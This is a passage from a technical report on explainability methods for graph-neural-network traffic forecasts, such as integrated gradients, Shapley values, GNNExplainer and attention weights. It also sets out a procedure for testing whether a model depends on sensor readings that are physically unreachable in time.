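$$g_{i\ell} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i\ell}}$$

Each reading's score is the slope of the forecast with respect to that reading, or how much the forecast would change per unit of change in the reading. The software that trains neural networks already computes these slopes, so one forward and one backward pass through the network give all 2,484 scores for a target in a region with 207 sensors and twelve lags. Each score belongs to one sensor and one lag, as the reachability rule requires.

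The made-up remote rule adds the latest speed change at distant sensor B to the latest speed at A. Its gradient is therefore 1 for the latest reading at A, 1 for the latest reading at B and −1 for the previous reading at B. The gradient shows the dependence on B even on an ordinary morning, when the forecast is correct.

A real network is nonlinear, so its gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. For example, a gate in STGCN hardly responds to small changes in its input when its value is near 0 or 1. If a very low speed at a distant sensor has pushed a gate close to 0, that reading may have changed the forecast by 20 km/h and still have a gradient close to zero.

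Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope over a path. The analyst picks a baseline $b$, which is a complete set of replacement readings, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual readings:

$$IG_{i\ell} = (x_{i\ell} - b_{i\ell}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i\ell}}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over perhaps 50 points replaces the integral, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The scores for all readings should add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast for the baseline. If the total is off, the path needs more points.

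Integrated gradients also give a score for each lag. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the path from the baseline to the input may pass through traffic unlike any in the training data, such as a state halfway between a free-flowing morning and a crash.

### Replacing readings and running the model again

A more direct method is to replace one reading, run the model again and see how far the forecast moves:

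$$r_{i\ell} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_{i\ell} \text{ replaced by } b_{i\ell})$$

Scoring every reading separately takes 2,484 extra runs per set of inputs. The same runs give scores for every target, because the model forecasts all sensors together. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it works for any combination of sensor and lag, including a block such as all unreachable readings from one sensor.

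The score depends heavily on the replacement value. The next table compares three replacement values for the latest reading from sensor B in the remote rule. B's reading is 86 km/h on the ordinary morning and 30 km/h on the morning of the crash, and its all-day mean is assumed to be 88 km/h.

| Replacement for B's latest reading | Score, ordinary morning | Score, crash morning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +86 | +30 |
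| All-day mean (88 km/h) | −2 | −58 |
| Typical reading at 7:25 (86 km/h) | 0 | −56 |

When zero replaces B's reading, the forecast appears to depend on B less on the crash morning than on the ordinary one. The score is also misleadingly positive, as if B's reading had raised the forecast, although the crash at B cut the forecast from 78 to 22 km/h. Using the typical reading as the replacement gives the answer most people would want, that the crash lowered the forecast by 56 km/h.

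The meaning of a zero also depends on whether the readings have been standardised. Many neural networks receive readings from which the training mean has been subtracted, with the result divided by the standard deviation, so a zero represents the training mean. In the raw data, a zero can mean standing traffic, an empty road or a missing value.

Replacing a sensor's reading with a typical one for the same hour can hide a dependence if the reading was already typical. On the ordinary morning, B scores 0 for this reason, although the remote rule takes its whole adjustment from B. One remedy is to draw replacements from several comparable mornings and average the absolute changes. If B read 80, 86 and 92 km/h at 7:25 on three other days, the changes are 6, 0 and 6 km/h, which average 4 km/h.

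Replacing a single lag can also create an impossible history, such as a speed that jumps from 30 to 86 and back within ten minutes. Such a sequence does not appear in the training data, so the forecast may change more because the input is unusual than because it depends on that lag. Replacing a run of lags with consecutive readings from one real day avoids most of this problem, but it gives one score for the run instead of one per lag.

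If a model has been trained to handle gaps in the data, the analyst can mark readings as missing instead. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) trained such a model on data from England with about 11 percent of readings missing, and gave it a separate input that flags each gap. Marking a reading as missing therefore gives that model a kind of input it was trained on, although the gaps in the data were concentrated in a small group of sensors.

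Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for deep learning-based traffic forecasting*, start from a desired forecast and search for the smallest change in the inputs that produces it. The search has four objectives: closeness to the desired forecast, closeness to the original inputs, a small number of changes, and plausibility of the changed inputs. They focus on contextual inputs rather than single sensor readings, but a search over readings could use the same plausibility objective to keep out impossible histories.

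### Shapley values

The effect of replacing one reading depends on what the other readings are. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over all the possibilities. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ readings, and let $v(S)$ be the forecast when the readings in a subset $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take replacement values. The score of reading $k$ is

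$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Equivalently, we can start from the replacement values and restore the actual readings one at a time in random order. The score for reading $k$ is the change in the forecast when that reading is restored, averaged over all orders. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast for the replacement values.

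An exact calculation requires the forecast for every subset of readings. With 2,484 readings there are $2^{2484}$ subsets, so analysts either sample some of them, which makes the result noisy, or score groups of readings.

Mo, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering the Precursors of Traffic Breakdowns Using Spatiotemporal Graph Attribution Networks*, combine both shortcuts. They trained an STGCN on data from Interstate 24 in Tennessee, divided into tenth-of-a-mile cells and ten-second steps. For each forecast, they drew two random masks, one over places and one over time steps, and set the masked inputs to zero. They then computed the scores with a weighted linear regression of the forecasts on the masks. Using separate masks for place and time reduces the number of unknowns from places *times* steps to places *plus* steps. But it gives only one score per place and one per time step,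 so the reachability rule cannot be applied to them directly. A version with one mask entry for each combination of place and time step would work, but it would take much more computation.

The most influential places in that study were not always the closest, and the lane next to a merging area was especially influential. This may well reflect how congestion forms at a merge. But Mo and colleagues filled the input cells by smoothing 30-second radar readings over space and time, so neighbouring cells shared information before the model received them. They also did not test the scores by retraining the model without the influential cells.

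### Why correlated sensors share or hide credit

The methods differ most when sensor readings are strongly correlated, as they are in traffic data. Suppose a model forecasts the lower of two speeds, one from a nearby sensor and one from a sensor too far away to matter. Both sensors typically read 90 km/h at this hour. Today the nearby sensor reads 32 km/h and the distant one reads 30 km/h, so the forecast is 30 km/h, 60 below usual.

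| Method | Distant sensor | Nearby sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (change per km/h) | 1 | 0 |
| Replacing one reading | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −60 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −31 | −29 |
| Replacing both readings together | −60 for the pair | |

Replacing the distant reading with 90 raises the forecast only to 32, because the nearby sensor also shows the slowdown. This test alone would suggest that the distant sensor barely matters. Integrated gradients attribute the whole effect to the distant sensor, because its speed is the lower one all along the path from baseline to actual readings. Shapley values split the credit almost evenly. All three results are calculated correctly, but they measure different things in a model where either sensor is enough to produce the low forecast.

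If the two sensors swap readings, every method gives the distant one a score of 0 except Shapley values, which give it −29. A single forecast is therefore a poor basis for judging whether the model depends on that sensor, and scores need to be averaged over many forecasts.

Two training runs can also produce equally accurate models with different sensor scores. When two sensors carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either with almost the same error, and the random starting values of its weights may decide which. A claim about a type of model therefore needs scores from several training runs, although one run is enough for a claim about the model it produced.

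### GNNExplainer and other masks

GNNExplainer, a method from 2019, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the model's output. It is the method that Sun and colleagues applied to the weekend forecast. In terms of information theory, the search is for a subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

$$I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

where $Y$ is the model's output, $H(Y)$ its entropy, or uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid G_S)$ the uncertainty that remains when only the subgraph is available. The first term is fixed once training is over, so the search has to reduce the second.

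Trying every subgraph is impossible, so the method gives each edge an adjustable number $M_{ij}$ and turns it into a weight between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$. For a forecast of speed or flow, a practical version of the objective is

$$\min_M \; \bigl(F(X, A \odot \sigma(M)) - F(X, A)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $A$ is the table of edge weights and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The first term keeps the masked forecast close to the original, and the second penalizes every retained edge. The analyst starts from random values of $M$, adjusts them over a few hundred steps with the model frozen, and reads the final mask as a set of importance scores.

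An edge mask doesn't show which lags a forecast depends on. GNNExplainer can also mask input features, which separates the lags when the features are a sensor's twelve readings, but it usually applies the same twelve mask values to every sensor. Applying the reachability rule requires a separate mask value for each sensor at each lag.

A high score for the edge between the target and its neighbour also does not show that the forecast depends on the neighbour, because the edge may be carrying information from a sensor four edges away. And a mask on the graph misses information that passes between sensors by other routes, such as the full weight matrices in the LSTM gates of Cui and colleagues' network.

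The search is also a weak point because, when sensors are correlated, many masks reproduce the forecast, and the starting values and the size of $\lambda$ influence which one it finds. In the example of the two low speeds, the nearby sensor alone reproduces the forecast to within 2 km/h. With a large enough penalty on edges, the search could drop the distant sensor, even though the forecast equals that sensor's reading exactly. Running the search several times at least shows how stable the result is.

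GraphMask, a related method, learns which edges can be removed without changing the output. In *Explainability techniques applied to road traffic forecasting using Graph Neural Network models*, García-Sigüenza, Llorens-Largo and colleagues (2023) applied several explanation methods to a recurrent traffic network with a learned graph. GraphMask had notably higher fidelity than the others, and the researchers could use it to discard up to 95 percent of the nodes. According to Li and colleagues, the study also found that the network used simpler information at low flows and richer information as flow rose.

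Discarding so many nodes suggests that most inputs are redundant, which is plausible for sensors that follow the same daily pattern. The remaining 5 percent are not necessarily the right ones, because a different 5 percent might do as well and the selection does not consider physical reachability.

### Explanations built into the model

The methods so far explain a model after training, but others train the model to select its own inputs. *Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Tang, Xia and Huang, 2023) introduced STExplainer, which learns simultaneously to forecast and to choose a subgraph that explains the forecast. Its objective measures how informative the subgraph is about the actual traffic, while GNNExplainer's measures how informative it is about the model's output. The difference matters for a method applied after training, because a sensor reading can be informative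 about future traffic even if the model doesn't use it.

STExplainer uses two graphs, one linking sensors and one linking time steps. Before processing the sensor graph, it compresses each sensor's whole window of readings into a single list of features, so a link between two sensors doesn't specify a time lag. An explanation can therefore include a distant sensor and the latest time step without showing whether the model used that sensor's reading from that time step.

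Two further models come from the group behind the GraphMask comparison. García-Sigüenza et al. (2025), in *Self Explainable Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, report that their model uses less information without losing accuracy. García-Sigüenza, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNEGCRN*, build the pruning of graph nodes into the model. If pruning cuts a sensor off completely, the analyst doesn't need to estimate its score for that model, but must still confirm the cut by changing the sensor's reading and checking whether the forecast changes at all.

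### Attention weights and learned links

Many traffic models contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each neighbour from the current data. If $e_{ij}$ is a learned measure of how well sensors $i$ and $j$ match, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

where the sum covers all neighbours of $i$. The new features of $i$ are the neighbours' features, averaged with these weights. Attention weights cost nothing to obtain because the model computes them anyway, and papers often present them as a map of spatial influence.

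Attention weights are weak evidence of dependence. They add up to 1 even when no neighbour affects the forecast, since later layers may not use the result. A weight's contribution also depends on the size of the feature it multiplies, so a small weight on a large feature may contribute more than a large weight on a feature near zero. Li and colleagues note that language researchers have published papers both for and against the claim that attention explains a model's output, and that traffic studies rarely check the weights against anything measured.

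Attention weights can also seem specific to a lag when they are not. The English model applies attention at every time step, but to features from a recurrent layer, which already contain the sensor's earlier history. The weight at 8:00 therefore applies to a summary of that history up to 8:00, not to the 8:00 reading alone.

*Unboxing the graph* (Tygesen, Pereira and Rodrigues, 2022) examined learned links in more detail than most studies. In its model, an encoder estimates the probability of a link between each pair of sensors from the latest window of data, so the graph can change from hour to hour. A decoder then makes the forecast by passing messages along links sampled with those probabilities. On the Bay Area data, a sensor received more links when traffic there was congested. At one congested sensor on a Saturday morning, the strongest links came from three sensors with even worse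 congestion. None was an immediate neighbour, and all were about 12 minutes away by car.

Tygesen and colleagues argue that this makes sense for forecasts up to an hour ahead, since readings from neighbouring sensors would soon be out of date. The reachability rule supports this for upstream sensors. If the 12 minutes correspond to 21 kilometres at 105 km/h, a congestion wave travelling at 18 km/h would need 70 minutes to cover the same distance from a downstream sensor. That sensor's latest reading would then be too recent to affect even the hour-ahead forecast. Each link has a single probability for all lags and forecast steps, so the probability cannot distinguish possible uses of a sensor from impossible ones.

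The link probabilities also do not capture all of the model's dependence on distant sensors. The encoder creates links based on the combined histories of all sensors, so a distant sensor can change the forecast by changing the links, even if it has no link to the target itself.

Tygesen and colleagues assume that the true graph of dependencies gives the most accurate forecasts, and therefore that a graph trained for accuracy approximates it. Their results give this assumption little support. The table shows the same decoder's mean absolute errors on the Bay Area data with different graphs.

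| Graph | 15 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.05 | 1.93 |
| Links between nearby sensors | 1.04 | 1.84 |
| Links between all sensors | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| Learned links | 1.02 | 1.78 |

Using all the other sensors together reduces the error of a fifteen-minute forecast by only 3 percent. Many different graphs could achieve that, so accuracy can hardly identify the true one. In a second experiment, on taxi trips in Manhattan, the model sent more messages to the busiest zones and fewer at weekends. Tygesen and colleagues attribute these differences in the learned links to the training objective, which penalises errors on large numbers most heavily.

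### Tests of whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, even if the model's behavior isn't sensible. Tang and colleagues point out that no traffic dataset comes with correct explanations to compare against, so researchers use indirect tests.

The usual test is fidelity. Royat, Moghadas and colleagues (2024), in *GINTRIP*, define it for traffic forecasts as the average absolute change when part of the input is masked:

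$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|F(G_i) - F(G_i^{\text{masked}})\bigr|$$

where $m$ is the number of test windows. The test has two versions. Masking the sensors that the explanation selected should change the forecast a lot, and masking all the others should change it little. Researchers report fidelity along with sparsity, which concerns how few sensors the explanation keeps, because an explanation that includes everything passes trivially.

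GINTRIP, which also selects its own sensors, scored higher than STExplainer on this measure. But each model explains its own forecasts, so the scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and how strongly the model reacts to masking. GINTRIP also selects sensors after a graph network has mixed their features, so a selected sensor may already carry information from sensors that the explanation leaves out. Its training rewards connected subgraphs, which could make an isolated distant sensor less likely to appear in the explanation.

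Fidelity is a replacement test and has the same weaknesses. The result depends on the replacement value, the masked input may be unlike any real traffic, and correlated sensors can supply the masked information. In the example of the two low speeds, an explanation that includes only the distant sensor would score poorly in the first version of the test, because masking that sensor changes the forecast by only 2 km/h.

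For some models, the architecture allows a cleaner check, because sensors outside the bound $R$ have a true score of zero and a faithful method must give them zero. An analyst can also score a simple formula with known dependence, such as the remote rule, before using the same software on a network. These checks catch faulty methods, but passing them does not prove that a method correctly scores correlated sensors inside the bound.

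### The Cambridge study of English detectors

Li and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested an internal score in two ways that most studies omit, by comparing it with measured traffic and by retraining the model with parts removed. Their data come from 498 loop detectors on England's main roads throughout 2019. In the main experiment, the model forecasts the next half hour from twelve half-hour readings of volume and speed.

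The model, ST-MetaNet, has an encoder that processes the history and a decoder that makes the forecast. Each contains one graph attention layer between two recurrent layers. In the original design, a fixed learned number sets how much a sensor's neighbours count. Li and colleagues replaced it with a gate that varies by sensor and time. If $h_t^{(i)}$ holds the features of sensor $i$ at time $t$ and $\tilde{h}_t^{(i)}$ the combined features of its neighbours, then

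$$\rho_t^{(i)} = \sigma\bigl(g_\rho([\tilde{h}_t^{(i)} \,\|\, h_t^{(i)}])\bigr)$$

$$\bar{h}_t^{(i)} = h_t^{(i)} + \rho_t^{(i)}\bigl(\tilde{h}_t^{(i)} - h_t^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $\|$ joins the two lists of features, $g_\rho$ is a small neural network and $\bar{h}_t^{(i)}$ is the result. At a gate value $\rho$ of 0, the sensor's update ignores its neighbours, and at 1 it consists of nothing else. The gate measures the neighbours' share as a whole, without distinguishing one neighbour from another.

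**Comparison with traffic.** Li and colleagues ranked the sensors by gate value and by measured flow at four times of day on a Monday and a Sunday. The rank correlation between gate value and flow was between 0.46 and 0.86. As a control, they compared gate value with distance from central London, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. The average gate value was higher on Monday than on Sunday for the 9:44 forecast, with no clear difference for the 15:44 forecast.

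This shows that the gate values are not arbitrary, but not that busy sensors need their neighbours more. The gate's inputs include the sensor's own recent volume, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the correlation.

**Closing the gates.** They next added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the average gate value times a strength $\lambda$, and trained the model at sixteen strengths. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the average encoder gate fell from 0.386 to 0.004, while the decoder gate was still at 0.089. The volume error was lowest at this strength, 118.1 vehicles an hour compared with 124.3 without a penalty. Speed forecasts became slightly worse.

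The penalty averages over all time steps, and the encoder gate has twelve time steps for every one the decoder gate has. Closing the encoder gate was therefore the easiest way to reduce the penalty, so the fact that it closed doesn't show that the decoder layer is the important one.

**Removing layers and retraining.** The last test deleted one or both graph layers and trained each version from scratch. The table gives the mean absolute error for volume, in vehicles per hour, for readings averaged over four intervals.

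| Graph layers | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 113.12 | 124.33 | 141.74 | 160.95 |
| Encoder layer removed | 118.32 | 118.32 | 136.07 | 159.62 |
| Decoder layer removed | 110.35 | 117.77 | 131.77 | not run |
| Both removed | 117.46 | 127.84 | 137.44 | 169.76 |

Removing either layer alone did little harm and often improved the forecasts, except at 15 minutes, where removing the encoder layer raised the error by 5.2 vehicles an hour. Removing both was worse than keeping both at three of the four intervals, but better at 60 minutes. Li and colleagues conclude that the two layers are largely redundant, so one can replace the other.

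The evidence for this is only suggestive. They trained each version once, and the validation errors were still fluctuating by about 4 vehicles an hour when training stopped, so they treat smaller differences as uninterpretable. At 30 minutes, the error with both layers removed is only 3.5 higher than with both kept, although it is about 10 higher than with one removed. With a different formula for the gate, keeping both layers was best at three of the four intervals.

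A model with nearly closed gates was still more accurate than one without graph layers. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, both gates averaged below 0.01, and the error was 118.3, compared with 127.8 for the model without graph layers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, when the gates were still open and information from neighbours shaped the rest of the network. The logistic function also never reaches zero, so some information can still pass through the gates.

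Internal scores of this kind describe one trained model. They do not prove that a forecast needs an input, because another sensor or another part of the model may be able to replace it. An input with a low score may still be useful, since two redundant layers can both look dispensable. Li and colleagues did not run GNNExplainer or GraphMask on the same model, so nobody knows whether those methods would have done better in the same test.

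### A recommended combination

For a question about physical reachability, the most practical approach is to score the sensors with two methods that fail in different ways, then retrain the model without the suspect sensors.

Integrated gradients are a good first method because they score every sensor and lag and take little enough compute to average over thousands of forecasts. The baseline should be typical readings for the same hour and day of the week. The second method should be to replace all of a forecast's unreachable readings at once, using values from several comparable days. Replacing them as a group keeps the model from getting the same information from another distant sensor, although it can still get it from reachable ones. If both methods give the unreachable readings substantial weight, the model almost certainly uses them. If integrated gradients find a large effect and replacement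 finds a small one, the likely reason is that nearby sensors carry the same information. Testing the model on days when the near and distant readings differ will show which it relies on.

Retraining without the suspect readings then shows whether the forecast needs them. A network that forecasts all sensors at once cannot simply drop a sensor, because a sensor that is unreachable for one target may be next door to another. One solution is to train a separate model for each of a few chosen targets, using only the readings reachable for that target. The inputs should include the time of day and the day of the week, since the distant sensors may have helped mainly by indicating the time. The models with and without the suspect readings each need several training runs with different starting values, so that the difference between them can be compared with the variation from run to run. The full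 English model took about two hours to train on a workstation without a graphics processor, so ten such runs would take less than a day, though training until the error settles would take longer.

If the error stays the same, the operator can switch to the restricted model without losing accuracy on the test data. The original model still uses the unreachable readings, however, so changes at those distant sensors can still affect its forecasts. If the error rises, the distant readings contained information that the remaining inputs lack, such as the effect of weather across the region.

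## Testing a model for impossible dependence

An analyst who has a list of unreachable readings and a dependence score for every reading can add up the unreachable readings' scores to estimate how much of a forecast comes from places that could not affect the target in time. This sum is easy to misread because it changes with the assumed speeds and the scoring method, and even a network with random weights can produce a large one. The analyst therefore needs to choose the speeds and scoring method in advance, and to compare the result with those of models for which the sum that the test should give is roughly known.

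### The procedure

1. **Choose targets and times.** Pick the target sensors and forecast times before computing any scores, so that nobody can select the striking cases afterwards. Include some targets at the edge of the network, where a model has fewer nearby sensors to draw on. Cover quiet and congested hours, and take whole days instead of scattered moments.
2. **Mark unreachable inputs.** For each target, apply the reachability rule to every combination of sensor and lag, using speeds at the fast end of the plausible range. If message signs or signals link distant places, make a second list that allows for them.
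3. **Score dependence.** Compute a score for every reading in every chosen forecast, for example with integrated gradients. Also replace all unreachable readings together and record how many km/h the forecast moves.
4. **Compute the violation share.** Divide the total absolute score of the unreachable readings by the total absolute score of all readings.
5. **Compare with controls.** Repeat steps 2 to 4, with the same code and settings, on three other models: an untrained one, one barred from unreachable inputs, and one trained on data with a planted distant shortcut.
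6. **Repeat over random seeds.** A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Train the model with at least five seeds and test each version.
7. **Report uncertainty.** Give the spread over seeds and days, along with the speeds, horizon, scoring method and baseline.

### The violation share

Write $s_{i\ell}$ for the dependence score of the reading at sensor $i$ with lag $\ell$, and $U$ for the set of unreachable readings. The violation share of one forecast is

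$$V = \frac{\sum_{(i,\ell)\in U} |s_{i\ell}|}{\sum_{(i,\ell)} |s_{i\ell}|}$$

The absolute values matter because signed scores can cancel. In the made-up remote rule, the gradients for the distant sensor's two readings are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. Their absolute values sum to 2, which is two thirds of the total, because the only other nonzero score is the 1 for the target's own latest reading.

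The next example, also made up, has four sensors, twelve readings from each and a five-minute horizon. The scores for each day add up to 1.

| Input | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own history | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sensor 3 km upstream | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Sensor 1 km downstream | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sensor 20 km upstream, latest reading | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Sensor 20 km upstream, eleven older readings | 0.06 | 0.10 |
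| **Violation share** | **0.09** | **0.40** |
| Share if lag is ignored | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At the speeds used earlier, an effect takes 1.7 minutes to reach the target from the sensor 3 kilometres upstream and 3.3 minutes from the one downstream, so all their readings could have affected it. Only the distant sensor's latest reading is too recent to have done so, as calculated earlier. The violation share is therefore 0.09 on the weekday and 0.40 on the weekend. An analyst who ignored lag and counted all of the distant sensor's readings as violations would get 0.15 and 0.50, wrongly including readings that could have affected the target.

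Both shares fall to zero if the assumed free-flow speed is 120 km/h instead of 105, because even the latest reading then satisfies the rule. A violation share at a single speed can depend entirely on one borderline reading, so the analyst should report it at several speeds. If the distant sensor were 40 kilometres upstream, its two latest readings would break the rule at either speed, and the finding would be much more secure.

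A share can rise because the unreachable readings matter more or because everything else matters less. Suppose the absolute scores add up to 20 km/h on the weekday and only 5 km/h on the weekend, when traffic flows freely and the forecast hardly differs from the baseline. If the unreachable reading contributes 1.8 km/h on the weekday and 2.0 km/h on the weekend, its share rises from 9% to 40% although its effect on the forecast has barely changed. A test report should therefore include the amount in km/h as well as the share.

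The same problem affects averages over many forecasts. If one forecast has a total score of 2 km/h, of which 1 km/h is unreachable, and another has 40 km/h, of which 2 km/h is unreachable, the average of the two shares is 27.5 percent. Adding up the scores before dividing gives 3/42, or about 7 percent. The second method is better because it keeps forecasts that depend on almost nothing from dominating the result.

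Violation shares are comparable only between forecasts with the same horizon. For an hour-ahead forecast with the same scores, the share would be zero on both days, because all twelve readings from 20 kilometres upstream have time to affect the traffic being forecast.

The meaning of a share also depends on the size of the network. In the example, one reading in 48 is unreachable, so a model that depended equally on every reading would have a share of 0.02. In a network with 207 sensors and 2,484 readings, perhaps 1,500 readings would be unreachable for a given target, and the same model would have a share of 0.60. A share of 0.40 would therefore be very high in the small network, but in the large one it would mean that the model depends more on reachable readings than an even spread would.

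### Controls

Each control checks for a different way in which the test itself can go wrong.

| Control | Expected result | What another result means |
|---|---|---|
| Model barred from unreachable inputs | Violation share of zero | An error in the code, or noise in the scores |
| Model trained with a planted shortcut | High score for the planted reading | The test misses real dependence, or the model never learned the shortcut |
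| Untrained model | No fixed value | Used for comparison with the trained model |

To build a barred model, the analyst multiplies the unreachable readings by zero before they enter the network. The analyst trains a separate model for each chosen target, as in the retraining test. Gradients, integrated gradients and replacement should all give these readings a score of exactly zero. If they don't, the likely cause is an ordinary coding mistake, such as storing the lags in reverse order or averaging over all sensors before zeroing the unreachable readings.

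Gap filling can cause a leak that the analyst would not find with the barred model alone. If the software fills a missing reading near the target with the regional average, distant readings enter the model as part of a nearby sensor's data, and the scores count them as reachable. To detect this, the analyst has to change a distant sensor's raw readings, rerun everything, including the gap filling, and check whether the forecast changes.

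Some scoring methods, such as Shapley values estimated by regression on random samples, give nonzero scores even to readings that cannot affect the forecast. If each of 1,500 unreachable readings has a meaningless score of 0.01 km/h, their absolute values add up to 15 km/h, which may be as much as all the real dependence. Similarly, GNNExplainer can leave weight on an edge that has no effect on the forecast, because only the penalty on retained edges lowers that weight from its random starting value, and the search may end while the weight is still well above zero. With such methods, the barred model's share measures the noise, and a trained model's share is evidence only if it is clearly higher.

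**The planted shortcut.** A test that always returned zero would pass the first control, so the second checks whether it can find a dependence that is really there. The analyst chooses a distant sensor $D$ whose latest reading is unreachable for target $T$, and draws a random pulse $p_t$ of −10, 0 or +10 km/h for every time step. The pulse goes into the data twice:

$$x'_D(t) = x_D(t) + p_t, \qquad y'_T(t+1) = x_T(t+1) + 0.5\,p_t$$

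Here $x$ denotes the original readings and $y'_T$ the value the model has to forecast. The target's own history and the readings of all other sensors do not change, so the latest reading at $D$ is the only input that contains the new pulse. A model has to use that reading to achieve the lowest error.

Before judging the test, the analyst should check that the model learned the shortcut. Its error on new data with the same kind of pulses should be lower than that of a barred model trained on the same planted data. If the error isn't lower, the control is uninformative. Otherwise, the test must give the latest reading at $D$ a high score, and adding 10 km/h to that reading should raise the forecast by about 5 km/h. Repeating this with pulses of 5 and 2 km/h shows how weak a dependence the test can detect.

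Some networks can't learn the shortcut because their architecture limits which sensors can affect a forecast. STGCN's graph convolutions reach only four edges, so $D$ has to be within four edges of the target but still too far away by road to matter. If no such sensor exists, the architecture already rules out the dependence for that target, provided that normalisation does not mix all the sensors.

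An independent pulse is also an easy case because no other sensor carries the same information, whereas in real data a distant reading usually overlaps with nearby ones. A harder test adds a noisy copy of the pulse to a sensor next to the target. The model can then get part of the information from a legitimate source, and the analyst can check whether the scoring method still finds $D$.

The untrained control has the same architecture as the model under test but keeps its random starting weights. Its violation share can be above zero, because a random network that connects all sensors does depend on all of them. Comparing the two models separates the effect of training from the effects of the architecture and scoring method. If both models have similar shares and rank the sensors in a similar order, the scores are weak evidence of what the trained model learned. A trained share well above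 the untrained one is a clear sign that training strengthened the use of distant readings. A lower share means that training shifted dependence toward reachable inputs, but the remaining dependence on distant sensors can still be large enough to spoil a forecast.

### Seeds and uncertainty

The following violation shares, again made up, show how much five seeds of the same network can differ.

| Seed | Weekday | Weekend | Difference |
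|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The difference is largest for the first seed, at 0.31, and almost zero for the fourth, so someone who trained only one model could have reported either result. The usual 95 percent interval for the mean difference, based on the spread of the five values, runs from 0.01 to 0.33. The share probably rises at weekends for this type of model, but by an uncertain amount. Taking the difference within each seed before averaging is better than comparing two separate averages, because it removes seed effects that are common to both days.

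An operator who runs the first model instead wants to know how that particular model behaves, so the relevant variation is between days, not between seeds. Forecasts made five minutes apart share eleven of their twelve readings from each sensor, so 288 forecasts from one Saturday amount to far fewer than 288 independent observations. A simple remedy is to resample whole days. The analyst draws as many days as the test contains, at random and with repeats, recomputes the violation share, and does this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval to report. This method is unreliable with only two or three weekend days, in which case it is better to list the share for each day.

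### The weekday-to-weekend finding

The best-known example of impossible dependence is the weekend case described at the start of this report. Sun and colleagues use it as a motivating example in their 2023 workshop paper, and an appendix to the same group's 2024 conference paper gives more detail about the training. In both papers, the three sensors that GNNExplainer picked were close to the target when the researchers tested the model on weekday data, and out of reach only when they tested it on weekend data.

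The published evidence is a single map of one target, sensor 718141, with three influential sensors for weekdays and three for weekends. In the workshop paper, Sun and colleagues write that the weekend sensors are "often physically far from the target sensor", which suggests that they looked at more than one case, but they give no count. The workshop paper has no distances for the map, no repeats of the finding with other seeds and no control models. In the appendix section on the finding, Sun and colleagues add that the distances "change significantly", but they give no numbers. They also present the map there as an illustration of a possible weakness, which is a fair description of what it can support.

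The claim that the sensors are out of reach compares the driving time with the five-minute forecast horizon. At 105 km/h, any sensor more than 8.75 kilometres away could be called too far by that comparison. But STGCN also received readings up to 55 minutes old, which allow more time for traffic to travel from the sensor. The next table shows how many of the twelve readings the reachability rule excludes, assuming that congestion waves travel at 18 km/h and correcting for five-minute averages.

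| Road distance | Excluded if upstream | Excluded if downstream |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0 | 5 |
| 15 km | 0 | 8 |
| 30 km | 2 | 12 |
| 50 km | 4 | 12 |

The model could have used every reading from the three sensors without breaking any physical limit if they were 10 or 15 kilometres upstream, but none of the readings if they were 30 kilometres downstream. Even exact distances would not show which readings the forecast depended on, because GNNExplainer's usual scores don't separate the lags.

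Most sensors in a large network are far from any given target. Suppose a network has 207 sensors, and 15 of the 206 other than the target are close enough to reach it in time. If an explanation method picked three of the 206 at random, all three would be too far away in 80 percent of cases, and all three would be close enough in about one case in 3,200. The weekday half of the map is therefore hard to explain by chance, but a failed explanation method would usually produce something like the weekend half.

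Such a failure is plausible at weekends. When traffic flows freely everywhere, most speeds are nearly constant and the forecast may depend only slightly on any other sensor. The explanation method still returns a top three, but their scores may hardly differ from those of the other sensors. Sun and colleagues mention in the workshop paper that a distant and a close sensor can have similar speed patterns when both are in free flow. Reporting the size of the violations in km/h alongside their share would distinguish a strong dependence on distant sensors from a weak dependence on every sensor.

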